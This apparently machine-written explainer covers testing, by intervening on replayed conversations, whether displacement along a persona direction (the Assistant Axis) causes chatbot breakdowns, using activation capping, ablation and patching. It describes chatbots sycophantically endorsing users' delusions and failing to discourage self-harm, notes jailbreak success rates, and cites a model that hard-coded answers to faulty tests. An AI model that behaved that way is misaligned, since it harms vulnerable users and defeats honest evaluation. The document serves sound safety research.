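# Testing whether a persona direction causes a chatbot breakdown by intervening on replayed conversations

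## What a persona direction is and why correlation does not explain a breakdown

A persona direction is a pattern in the internal activity of a language model that varies with the character the model is playing. Researchers find one by recording the activity while the model answers as one character and again while it answers as another, then taking the difference. They can then measure, as a single number at each turn of a conversation, how close the model is to either character.

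That number often changes when a chatbot breaks down. A breakdown is a conversation in which a deployed chatbot behaves in a harmful or bizarre way that its developer did not intend, such as assuring a deluded user that the delusion is true or encouraging a lonely user to cut off friends and family. Researchers who recreated such conversations with simulated users found that the chatbot's internal activity shifted away from its usual character as its replies got worse. The shift may have caused the bad replies, merely accompanied them, or resulted from them. Observing more conversations will not show which, because all three possibilities can produce the same record. To test whether the shift caused the behavior, researchers can intervene by replaying the conversation with the shift removed and checking whether the behavior still occurs.

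### Activations, projections and displacement

A chatbot produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The network processes the conversation so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Nearly all chatbots are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. Qwen 3 32B has 64 layers and Llama 3.3 70B has 80. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect.

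A transformer carries a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them. This running total is the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation. Layers pass information forward through the residual stream, so a change made there can affect the words the model produces.

A list of numbers is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Write $h$ for an activation and $v$ for a direction scaled to length one. The projection of $h$ along $v$ is

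$$\langle h, v\rangle = h_1v_1 + h_2v_2 + \dots + h_dv_d .$$

In two dimensions, the activation $h = (2, 1)$ has a projection of $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$ onto the persona direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Subtracting $2v$ from $h$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose projection is zero. This remainder is the part of the activation that the projection does not measure, and in a real model with thousands of dimensions, it makes up most of the activation.

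The displacement is the projection in a given conversation minus its usual value when the model behaves normally. If the usual value is 5 and the projection in the conversation is 2, the displacement is −3.

The usual way to find a persona direction is to take a difference of means. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) gives the general form, which is to average the activations over the tokens of each response, average again over all the responses that show a trait, and subtract the same average for responses that do not show it. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common but keeps any difference between them, including unwanted ones. If the in-character responses also happen to be more ornate, some of the ornateness ends up in the direction.

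### How the Assistant Axis was built

Developers train a chatbot to answer as one character, a helpful AI assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines where that character sits among the others a model can play, using three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers began with 275 roles, from gamer and editor to oracle and hive, and five system prompts for each (a system prompt is the standing instruction a model receives before the user's first message). They also wrote 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as what one thinks of people who take credit for others' work. Asking every question under each prompt produced 1,200 responses per role. For the default Assistant, they collected another 1,200 responses to the same questions, using four prompts that told the model to answer as itself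 and one run with no system prompt.

Models sometimes refuse a role or play it half-heartedly, so a second language model graded every response as fully role-playing, somewhat role-playing or not role-playing. The team threw out the last group and kept the other two apart, requiring at least ten responses before a role counted. Averaging the residual stream over all the response tokens that remained gave one role vector for each role and grade. The Assistant Axis, computed separately at every layer, is then

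$$a = \bar h_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r ,$$

the mean activation of the default Assistant minus the mean of the $R$ fully role-playing vectors. A high projection means that the activation resembles the default Assistant's. A low one means that it resembles the average role-played character's.

Lu and colleagues found further support for this direction by running a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, on the role vectors alone. In all three models, the leading component ran from roles like the bard, ghost and trickster to roles like the evaluator, analyst and consultant. The default Assistant lay within 3% of the range from one end of this component, but somewhere in the middle of the next nine. The leading component was also fairly close in direction to the Assistant Axis. Their cosine similarity, which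 is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, exceeded 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

The far end of the axis, though, is an average over hundreds of characters, most of them harmless. The axis is constructed to measure how unlike the Assistant a persona is, without regard to harm. Even all the components of this persona space together explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations on ordinary chat responses. The rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the text.

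### The correlational evidence

Lu and colleagues ran a two-turn experiment to test whether distance from the Assistant correlates with harmful replies. On the first turn, they gave the model one of the 275 role prompts and one of ten questions unrelated to the role or the later request, which made 2,750 openings. On the second turn, they gave it a harmful request, such as one for ways to carry out a ransomware attack. They paired each opening with 440 such requests, for about 1.2 million combinations. They then compared the average projection during the first reply with the share of second replies that a judge model labelled harmful.

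Harm rose with distance from the Assistant, with a moderate correlation of r = 0.39 to 0.52, so the projection accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variance in harm between openings. It misses, for example, the difference between an angel and a demon. Prompts to play either role moved the model about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Harmful replies were very rare at the Assistant end. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, wrote in its summary that distant personas enabled harm "sometimes (though not always)".

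A strength of this experiment is that the projection comes from the first reply and the harm from the second, so the harmful words cannot have affected the projection. But the role prompt, such as an instruction to be a demon, is still in the context when the harmful request arrives, whatever the model's projection. Lu and colleagues varied the prompt and only observed the projection, so we would expect projection and harm to be associated even if the prompt alone caused the harm.

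Their longer conversations raise the same difficulty. Other language models played the user for up to 15 turns, in 100 conversations on each of four topics. The projection stayed near the Assistant's range in conversations about coding or writing, and fell when the user worked through emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature. The team then converted 15,000 of the user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning. These summaries predicted the projection of the next reply well, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.53 to 0.77, but they predicted the change in projection from the model's previous reply poorly, with an R² of 0.10.

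These figures fit an account in which each reply's projection depends mostly on the latest user message, and a long decline comes from a long run of messages that lower the projection. This account is simpler than the one suggested by the literature's term "persona drift", in which the projection slides slowly with its own momentum. History still matters indirectly because, as Lu and colleagues point out, what the user writes depends on what came before. The messages that lowered the projection most included disclosures of emotional distress and demands that the model describe its inner experience, and conversations about delusions and despair are full of both. The user's message is therefore an obvious candidate for a cause of both the displacement and the bad reply.

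### Three causal structures behind one correlation

In a documented conversation, meaning a real exchange whose transcript survives, the projection may fall as the replies turn harmful. At least three causal explanations are consistent with this pattern.

One possible explanation is that the displacement causes the behavior. The user's message would push the activations away from their usual values, later layers would compute from the displaced values, and words that the default Assistant hardly ever writes would become likely.

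Another possibility is that the user's message causes both the low projection and the breakdown. For example, a user might insist for the tenth time that the model has awakened and that only they can see it. This message lowers the projection because it calls for self-reflection. It also invites agreement, and the model's tendency to agree with users might depend on entirely different directions in the residual stream. This could explain the best-known case, since Lu and colleagues attribute the replies in their delusion conversation to "sycophantic reinforcement of the user's beliefs", where sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

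The common cause could also be inside the model. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) split the residual stream of a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active parts at a time. Some of the features distinguished detached answering from immersed storytelling and role-play. These features sometimes switched on in ordinary use when a user expressed strong emotion, and the replies then turned theatrical. Danilov and colleagues regard this state as a correlate of drift along the Assistant Axis. If features like these both drive the harmful text and lower the projection, the projection would fall during a breakdown without causing it, and holding the projection fixed would not prevent the harmful text.

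The remaining possibility is reverse causation, in which the harmful words, once written, produce the displacement. A chatbot processes its own earlier output as it generates each new token, so after a sentence in the voice of a mystic, the following activations are those of a model continuing a mystic's speech. This is a serious worry for the Assistant Axis because it was built entirely from activations at response tokens, most of which followed text already in character. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark built on long coding sessions, gave 23 models a transcript they had not written, and some of them departed substantially from their usual assistant manner. The benchmark measured behavior and not activations, so it supports the claim that text in the context can change how a model behaves, but not the claim that it produces the displacement.

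The three structures make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter removes the displacement and leaves the user's message alone.

| Structure | Path | Prediction after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement produces behavior | message → displacement → behavior | The behavior stops or becomes rarer |
| Message produces both | message → displacement; message → behavior | The behavior continues at the same rate |
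| Behavior produces displacement | message → behavior → displacement | The first harmful words appear as before |

Removing the displacement does not by itself distinguish a common cause from reverse causation, since the behavior survives in both cases. Timing can help. If the user's message causes both the displacement and the behavior, the projection may already be low when the reply begins. If the words of the reply cause the displacement, the projection falls only after the first of them. Averaging over all the tokens of a turn, as Lu and colleagues did in their case studies, obscures this difference.

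Real conversations can also combine these causal structures. Harmful words in the fifth reply may shift the activations during the sixth, and that shift may then make the sixth reply worse. Researchers therefore have to specify which reply a causal claim is about.

### Readable directions that do not drive behavior

Interpretability researchers have repeatedly found quantities that they could read from a model's activations but that had little or no part in producing the behavior. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a language model that, at one stage of training, did worse than chance on a two-way choice. One direction in its activations separated inputs containing a repetition from inputs without one, and seemed a plausible source of the errors. If the direction had caused them, subtracting it should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290 when the experimenters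 subtracted the direction once, and to 0.230 when they subtracted four times as much.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a direction that tracks whether a statement is true, and that does affect behavior, in a version of Gemma 2 instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the activations into features and ranked them twice, by alignment with the truth direction and by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. The top 100 features on each list had only 12 in common. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that only aligned with the direction flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Yet removing the features that only aligned shifted the direction's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones. A persona direction averaged over hundreds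 of roles could be a similar mixture, in which only a small part affects behavior.

Activations can also affect a model's output when the relevant information is hard to read from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in image-recognition transformers that count objects. The count was hard to read from some middle-layer activations, yet swapping them changed the answer. A weak correlation between projection onto the Assistant Axis and harm would therefore not have ruled out a causal role for the axis, just as a strong correlation does not prove one.

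### The claim as a counterfactual

What the test has to establish is a claim about something that did not happen: in this conversation, with the same messages from the user, the model would not have behaved as it did had its projection stayed at the usual value. Chatbots choose tokens partly at random, so one transcript is a single draw and the claim has to concern rates. Let $c$ be the conversation up to and including a given user message, $B$ the event that the next reply shows the harmful behavior, and $\delta$ the displacement. The comparison is between

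$$p_0 = P(B \mid c) \quad\text{and}\quad p_1 = P(B \mid c,\ \mathrm{do}(\delta = 0)).$$

The "do", a notation from causal inference, means that the experimenter sets the displacement to zero. This differs from selecting conversations in which it was already zero, which would mostly be requests for help with code. The displacement has a causal role in the breakdown to the extent that $p_1$ is lower than $p_0$. Experimenters can remove the displacement by steering (adding a fixed multiple of the direction to the activations), ablation (setting the projection to zero or to a chosen average) or activation capping (moving the projection back to a threshold only when it has passed that threshold).

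This is a claim of necessity, meaning that without the displacement there would be no breakdowns, or far fewer. Sufficiency would mean that inducing the displacement in a conversation that was going well causes a breakdown. A condition can be necessary without being sufficient, as oxygen is for a house fire.

Lu and colleagues have some evidence that moving a model away from the Assistant can be enough to produce bizarre behavior. When they steered the three models this way, the models took on assigned roles more completely, in some cases inventing a birthplace or years of professional experience, and at extreme strengths Llama and Gemma lapsed into mystical prose whatever the question. The evidence is weaker for harmful behavior. Steering away raised the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) only slightly, though these jailbreaks already worked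 between 65% and 89% of the time, which left limited room for an increase. The angel role is also evidence that moving away is not sufficient for harm, since it moved the model as far from the Assistant as the demon role did but led to less harm. Lu and colleagues' interpretation is that leaving the Assistant persona "opens up the possibility" of harmful traits, which makes leaving it close to a necessary condition for those traits but well short of a sufficient one.

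An experiment that shifts a model along a persona direction cannot replace one that removes a shift already present. A strong push shows what effects the direction can produce, but the original breakdown may have had another cause. The push may also change more than the direction's label suggests. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model's activations distinguished going along with a user from agreeing on the facts, yet adding a single direction to the residual stream affected both behaviors and could not target either one separately.

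A test of necessity can also miss a real cause. If the message would have produced the same reply through another mechanism, the breakdown will still occur after the displacement is removed, even if the displacement contributed to it in the original conversation. A breakdown that persists after removal therefore shows that the displacement wasn't necessary, not that it had no effect.

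## Setting up a replay in which the breakdown recurs

Before removing the displacement, an experimenter has to show that the breakdown recurs when the displacement is left in place. If the replayed conversation goes well without an intervention, it will probably go well with one too, so the good replies won't be evidence about the displacement. The experimenter therefore needs a model with editable activations, a definition of the harmful behavior written beforehand, and a baseline rerun (the same replay on the same model with no intervention) in which that behavior occurs often enough for a drop to be visible.

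### The model and the behavior

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The conversations came from a collection of 391,562 messages, in which GPT-4o wrote 89.5% of the chatbot's side and GPT-5 wrote the rest. OpenAI keeps the weights of both models private, so nobody outside the company can edit their activations.

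Researchers without access to GPT-4o's weights have to replay these conversations on an open-weight substitute, so their results are about the substitute. If capping activations along the persona direction stops Qwen from endorsing a delusion, displacement along that direction contributes to Qwen's behavior, but GPT-4o may have broken down for a different reason. *The Assistant Axis* avoided this problem by studying conversations in which Qwen and Llama themselves had broken down, but the users were simulated, which made the conversations less realistic.

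Experimenters have to define the behavior before seeing the results, because anyone who reads the capped replies first can choose whichever definition makes the cap look most effective. DelusionEval took its definitions from the study that had gathered the messages, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). That study reduced 53 candidate behaviors to 28, each with a written description and examples that do and do not fit. DelusionEval uses 16 of them, all concerning the chatbot. Four make up its "delusional" category: endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient, claiming abilities the chatbot lacks, and bringing in metaphysical themes.

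A second language model, the judge, reads each reply and the preceding messages, then scores the reply from 0 to 10 for how well it fits a description. A cutoff, 7 for each of the four delusional behaviors, turns the score into a yes or no. In the earlier study, a Gemini judge agreed with human annotators on 560 messages with a kappa of 0.566, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' kappa with one another was 0.613. DelusionEval switched to GPT-5.1, which had a slightly lower kappa of 0.509 on the 16 behaviors and matched the human majority on 79.8% of labels.

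An error rate of one label in five doesn't ruin a comparison between two runs, but it does shrink the difference between them. If the judge flags a share $s$ of the truly bad replies and a share $f$ of the good ones, then

$$\text{observed difference} = (s - f)\times \text{true difference}.$$

With $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$, a true drop of 20 points is measured as 12 points. This assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in both runs, which may not be true if the intervention also changes the style of the replies.

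### Fixed-history and free-running replay

Call the original user messages $u_1, u_2, \dots$ and the original replies $a_1, a_2, \dots$. In a fixed-history replay, the model receives the original transcript up to a user message and writes only the next reply. To test the fifth reply, the experimenter supplies the first four exchanges and the fifth user message, scores what the model writes, and throws it away. The test of the sixth reply starts again from the original transcript. In a free-running replay, the experimenter sends the original user messages in order and leaves the model's own new replies, $a'_1, a'_2, \dots$, in the context. When the model answers message $u_t$, its context is

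$$\text{fixed: } (u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, u_t) \qquad \text{free: } (u_1, a'_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, a'_{t-1}, u_t).$$

DelusionEval is a fixed-history replay. Moore and colleagues cut the transcripts into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages and turned each user message in a window into a test. This produced 589 different histories. Each model wrote one reply per test.

A fixed-history replay directly estimates $p_0$ and $p_1$, the rates of the behavior with and without the displacement, because the text before the reply is identical in both conditions. It can also show where in the conversation the displacement began to matter, for example if removing it changes the reply to the eighth message but not to the third.

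A drawback of the fixed history is that by the tenth user message, the context contains nine of the original chatbot's replies, some of which may already be harmful. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which modeled how users and chatbots influence each other over such conversations, found that the strongest pathway sustaining delusional content ran from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for chatbots that call software tools, warns of a related effect: a model given another's replies as history begins to imitate their style. An intervention could therefore fail at the tenth message, even if the displacement started the behavior at the second, because the text in the context is enough to continue it. The original chatbot's replies may also lead a substitute model into a breakdown it would never have reached on its own, a limitation that Moore and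 colleagues acknowledge.

A free-running replay can show what happens when the intervention is present from the first message. If an early capped reply is more measured, the next reply follows a more measured conversation, and small effects can build up. This setup is closer to what a developer would see after deploying a cap. However, any later reply reflects both the cap and the changed history, and separating their effects requires another control.

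In a free-running replay, the user's messages stay the same whatever the model replies. Suppose a chatbot originally announced that it had awakened, and the user answered, "Then I'm telling my sister tonight." In the capped replay, the model instead explains that it is a language model with no evidence of an inner life, but the user's next message is the same. A real user might have argued, changed the subject or closed the window, so the replay is no longer a realistic conversation from this point on.

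The mismatch between the replayed user messages and the capped model's replies could bias the result in either direction, and it is hard to predict which. The user may seem to press on as though the model had agreed, which could push a capped model toward breakdown more than a real conversation would. Or the odd message might prompt the model to stop and correct a misunderstanding, which would make the cap look more effective than it is. *The Assistant Axis* replayed user messages word for word and reported that this did not badly disrupt the flow, but that was an impression from a handful of case studies.

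In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations about tasks such as coding and mathematics, changing only the model's earlier replies. They define the resulting effects as conditional on the recorded user messages, so their conclusions don't cover how users would have adapted. When they replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again, the average score across 2,973 conversations rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

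They also replaced one reply at a time, keeping the transcript before it and letting the model write everything after it. Of 237 conversations chosen because they had gone badly, 63.7% contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the outcome, though most replacements changed nothing. The same approach would suit a persona experiment. Keeping the original transcript up to the message before the first harmful reply, and running freely from there, confines the mismatch to the later part.

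A simulated user who reacts to the new replies would avoid the mismatch. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built one in *TurnFlow* for a benchmark of everyday requests. They found that a language model improvising the user could depart from its scenario or disclose facts at the wrong time, so they used fixed rules to decide what the user does on each turn and let the model choose only the wording. In a replay of a documented conversation, a simulated user would also replace the person whose breakdown the experiment is meant to explain.

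### Why the original transcript is the wrong baseline

Moore and colleagues found delusional behavior in 50.3% of GPT-4o's replies when it was rerun without any intervention, compared with 86.2% of the replies in the original transcripts. The other harmful categories also fell: sycophancy from 62.2% to 35.5%, claims of friendship, romance or a unique bond from 67.0% to 36.0%, and replies that facilitated harm from 11.7% to 6.7%. Replies that endorsed the user's delusion fell even more, from 85.4% to 36.7%.

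If someone with access to GPT-4o's activations capped them and got delusional behavior in 45% of replies, that rate would be about 41 points lower than in the original transcripts but only about 5 points lower than in the baseline rerun. The other 36 points disappeared when the model was rerun without the cap, so a comparison with the transcripts would wrongly attribute them to the cap.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the conversations. For each behavior, they computed the share of messages showing it in each window and began with the top tenth of windows, relaxing this cutoff for rarer behaviors. They then favored windows that showed the behavior clearly, and eight team members checked by hand that it was there. This is a sensible way to collect breakdowns, but it favors windows in which the chatbot's random sampling happened to produce one.

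A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a chatbot has an even chance of going wrong in every reply, whatever the user writes. Across a large number of windows with ten replies each, the worst tenth would average about 77% bad replies by luck alone. If the same chatbot were rerun on those same windows, the average would return to 50%. Real windows differ in how strongly they invite a bad reply, and one bad reply makes another more likely, so we can't use this calculation to estimate how much of the 36 points is luck.

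Moore and colleagues offer other explanations. The original chatbots may have had system prompts or memories of earlier conversations that the replay lacked, or may have run on slightly different versions of the model. The comparison is also between GPT-4o and a mix of models, because GPT-4o wrote only 64% of the original replies in the selected windows. An unidentified model wrote 26%, and GPT-5 and others wrote the rest.

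Missing deployment details do not always make a rerun milder. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports 56 simulated conversations of 20 turns, some in the ordinary ChatGPT interface and some through the API, the connection that programmers use. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behavior through the API, the opposite of what one would expect if API access explained the DelusionEval gap. In tests of GPT-5 through the same API endpoint, negative behaviors outnumbered positive ones by about ten to one in August 2025, but by October the ratio had reversed. The sample is small, but a change that large could hide the effect of a cap if the capped and uncapped runs were months apart. Downloaded weights do not change over time, which is another advantage of an open-weight model, provided that both runs use the same system prompt and sampling settings.

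Choosing conversations by how the original chatbot behaved does not bias a comparison between two new runs, because both start from the same histories. But the comparison becomes biased if the experimenter also selects on the baseline rerun. Suppose the model gives a harmful reply half the time. If the experimenter runs the baseline once and keeps only the conversations that went wrong, the selection makes the baseline rate 100%. A cap that does nothing will then seem to halve the rate. To avoid this, the experimenter can use one set of baseline reruns to choose the conversations and a fresh set to measure the rate.

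### When the behavior is too rare or the history too short

Open-weight models may not break down often enough to test an intervention. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the smaller models in DelusionEval, showed delusional behavior in about 12.8% of its replies and endorsed the user's delusion in 9.0%. Even a perfect intervention could lower the first rate by only about 12.8 percentage points, because the rate is already close to zero (a floor effect).

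A low breakdown rate also means the experiment needs more replies. With a baseline of 12.8%, an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the rate at the usual 5% significance level requires about 330 replies per condition, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. With a baseline of 50.3%, about 55 are enough. The real requirement is higher because the formula assumes independent replies, and replies from the same conversation are not independent.

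One way to avoid the floor effect is to use a more susceptible model. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, also open-weight, endorsed delusions in 19.4% of replies at the same reasoning setting, though it takes far more computing power to run and edit. Another is to generate many replies to each conversation history, select the histories that often produce a breakdown, and take the measurements on newly generated replies. Either choice limits the claim to models or conversations in which breakdowns are common, which is acceptable for testing what causes a breakdown but not for estimating how often breakdowns happen.

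The baseline may also be low because the replay begins too late. The main DelusionEval histories average 18.6 messages, while the conversations behind them could run to hundreds. Moore and colleagues kept the histories short because longer ones would have cost much more to run and were too hard to strip of identifying details by hand. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.4, they added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

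Some of this rise may reflect a change in the sample, since only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add. But in a regression that controlled for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behavior, every 100 added messages were still associated with about 4 points more delusional behavior and about 4 points less discouragement of harm. The added history therefore seems to have an effect beyond lengthening the record of bad replies. Leaving it out can lower the baseline and may remove part of the cause that the experiment is meant to identify. If the transcript is available and fits in the model's context, the experimenter should restore it before concluding that the model is immune.

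### A verbatim replay that produced no failures

Even a complete transcript may not be enough to reproduce a breakdown. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated the failure of "Paul", a personal agent that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user over the chat service Discord. Between conversations, a scheduler sent Paul check-ins called heartbeats. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, the agent responded to an ordinary greeting as if Paul were somebody else and claimed that it could not message the user on Discord.

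Fraile Navarro rebuilt the incident from a backup with the same model version, including a word-for-word replay of the conversation that led up to the failure. The failure did not occur in any of the 46 probes. The obvious explanation had been that the repetitive heartbeats gradually displaced the persona.

In all 46 probes, the replay's system prompt contained the description of Paul, which the deployed agent lacked. The deployment software supplied that description when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. The conversation history was still there, so the omission was not visible in the transcript. Fraile Navarro found it by reading the source code, then confirmed it by logging the requests sent to the model. In a two-turn session, the system prompt was 44,654 characters long on the first turn and 27,478 on the second.

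When the replay left out the description on resumed turns, 37 of 40 sessions failed in at least one of the ways seen in the incident, compared with none of the 20 sessions that always included it. Restoring the description for the final message prevented the failure in all 10 sessions. More heartbeats, within the range of 1 to 15, did not increase the failure rate. The conversation still affected the outcome, since the agent kept its persona in all 20 sessions where a rich exchange with a person, rather than a heartbeat, came before the description disappeared.

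If someone had applied an activation cap in the first replay, all 46 probes could have come out well, and without a baseline rerun the cap would have seemed to fix the breakdown completely. When asked who they were, agents without the description usually identified themselves as Claude, the model's default identity. This looks like a return to the Assistant, although Fraile Navarro tested one model in one deployment and did not measure its activations. A cap designed to stop a model from leaving the Assistant would therefore be unlikely to fix this failure.

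For many documented conversations, nobody outside the company knows what system prompt or stored memories the chatbot had when it broke down. An experimenter can try several plausible versions in the baseline rerun, keep one that reproduces the breakdown, and again use fresh runs to measure how often it recurs. The test then applies to the breakdown under that reconstructed setup, which may differ from the one the original user encountered.

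## Choosing how to remove the displacement

Once a baseline rerun reproduces the breakdown, the experimenter must choose a value to replace the displaced projection. It could be zero, the average for normal replies, an enforced minimum, or the value from a similar conversation that went well. The conclusion about the breakdown can depend on this choice, as well as on which layers and tokens are edited and at which turn the editing begins.

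### Five ways to change the projection

The projection of an activation $h$ along a unit persona direction $v$ is $p = \langle h, v\rangle$. Each method in the table adds a multiple of $v$ to $h$, which changes $p$ and leaves the part of $h$ orthogonal to $v$ unchanged.

As an example, let $v = (0, 1)$, so the projection is the second number, and let higher numbers mean closer to the Assistant. Suppose normal replies have an average projection of −1. A token from a breakdown has the activation $(3, -4)$, so its displacement from that average is −3. A token from a normal reply has the activation $(3, 1)$, so it is more Assistant-like than average.

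| Method | New activation | (3, −4) becomes | (3, 1) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, with $s = 2$ | $h + s\,v$ | (3, −2) | (3, 3) |
| Zero ablation | $h - p\,v$ | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Mean ablation, with average $\mu = -1$ | $h + (\mu - p)\,v$ | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Activation capping, with threshold $\tau = -1$ | $h + \max(\tau - p,\ 0)\,v$ | (3, −1) | (3, 1) |
| Patching, with a matched value $p^* = -1.5$ | $h + (p^* - p)\,v$ | (3, −1.5) | (3, −1.5) |

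Steering tests whether raising every projection by $s$ makes the behavior rarer. It pushes displaced and normal tokens equally. In the example, it removes two thirds of the displacement from the breakdown and moves the normal token to 3, which may be higher than the model ever reaches by itself. Steering at several strengths is useful for measuring a dose response, meaning whether the breakdown rate falls as the push grows. Lu and colleagues set the strength relative to the average length of the activations at the layer they steered, so that a given setting means roughly the same thing in different models.

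Zero ablation sets the projection to zero at every token and tests whether the behavior survives. The projection then carries no information about the conversation, but zero may be an unusual value for the model, so a change in behavior could come from the unusual value rather than from the lost information.

Mean ablation holds the projection at its usual value, which is the most literal way to carry out $\mathrm{do}(\delta = 0)$. It tests whether the breakdown would occur if the projection never departed from normal in either direction. However, it also removes harmless variation, such as the 2 points by which the normal token in the example exceeds the average.

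Activation capping tests whether the breakdown would occur if the projection could not fall below the threshold. It changes only values below the threshold, which fits the hypothesis that leaving the Assistant persona causes the harm. It is also the only method in the table that leaves $(3, 1)$ unchanged.

Patching replaces the projection with one recorded in a matched conversation. It tests whether the breakdown would occur if the projection had its normal value for this kind of conversation, which may differ from the average over all conversations.

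How the displacement changes over time can help an experimenter choose between steering and capping. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied a model that cheated on programming tasks, for example by writing in the expected answers to faulty tests. They built a direction that pointed toward cheating and noticed that the projection onto it became especially volatile shortly before the model cheated. This suggested brief spikes rather than a steady shift, which was one of their reasons for trying a cap. A cap acts on the spikes and leaves most other tokens unchanged. If the displacement lasts for a whole reply, steering and capping will have more similar effects.

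### Why zero is not a neutral value

In the example, zero ablation raises the projection of $(3, -4)$ by 4, although the displacement was only 3. The edited token ends up closer to the Assistant than an average normal reply, so if the breakdown stops, the extra shift might be responsible. The same ablation lowers $(3, 1)$ to $(3, 0)$, which moves a good reply away from the Assistant.

The problem can be much worse when a projection of zero lies outside the range between the two averages used to compute a difference-of-means direction. Suppose the default Assistant's responses have an average projection of 30 and role-playing responses have an average of 20. Zero ablation would move a typical Assistant response from 30 to 0, three times the distance between the two averages, and could cause the breakdown that the experimenter hoped to remove.

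Researchers who ablate whole components of a network, such as a layer's output, have run into the same difficulty. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that a zero can be so unusual that it sends a strong signal to the next part of the network. If the goal is to withhold a value, the mean is arguably a better replacement because it is the best general estimate of what the value would have been.

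However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting parts of image-recognition networks to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. This may be because individual units in such networks are often inactive, which makes zero a common value for them. The projection along a persona direction has no comparable inactive state. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) develops another approach, which is to search for the constant that does the least harm to the model's predictions. A persona experiment could similarly look for the fixed projection that degrades ordinary conversations least.

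An experimenter who uses mean ablation must also choose which replies to average. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, mean ablation deletes the information that varies across the chosen examples and preserves what is constant across them. If the average covers normal replies on every subject, ablation removes the usual difference between a conversation about grief and one about code, along with anything peculiar to the breakdown. If it covers only replies that handled distressed users well, ablation preserves the shift that such conversations normally bring. The second average gives a fairer test of a breakdown with a distressed user, because a model can presumably depart somewhat from the way it discusses code without doing harm.

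### Patching from a matched conversation

Patching narrows the comparison further, to a single similar conversation that goes well. Suppose the user wrote, "You have awakened, and only I can see it." The experimenter might change this to "My sister thinks you have awakened, and only she can see it." The subject and most of the words are the same, but the user no longer holds the belief. The projection recorded in the second conversation estimates the effect of the subject alone on the model, and patching it into the first removes only the difference between the two projections.

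A baseline rerun that happened to go well is a poor source for the matched value. In a fixed-history replay, the good and bad reruns share the same text until the model writes its first new token, so their activations up to that point are the same, and patching from one to the other would change nothing. After that point, the good rerun's projection partly reflects the good words the model has already written, so patching it in would bring some of the outcome into the supposed cause.

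The reply in a matched conversation will have different words and a different length, so its tokens will not line up with those of the original reply. The experimenter can use the average projection over the matched reply, or patch only the token just before the reply begins. Several matched versions are better than one because any single rewording may shift the projection for an irrelevant reason. Writing matched versions of a documented conversation with hundreds of messages is laborious, so a mean over similar conversations is a reasonable substitute.

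### How Lu and colleagues set their cap

Lu and colleagues write activation capping as

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

For $h = (3, -4)$ and $\tau = -1$, the minimum is −3, and subtracting $-3v$ gives $(3, -1)$, as in the table. The formula works only if $v$ has length one. With $v = (0, 2)$, the projection would be −8, the minimum −7, and the edited activation $(3, 10)$, far beyond the threshold. The raw difference between two averages rarely has length one, so the experimenter has to rescale it first.

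To choose $\tau$, the team computed projections for the 912,000 responses per model that they had used to map the persona space. They tried thresholds at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these projections. They also varied which layers to cap, moving a block of adjacent layers up and down the network. The blocks were 4, 8 or 16 layers wide in Qwen 3 32B and 8, 16 or 24 layers wide in Llama 3.3 70B.

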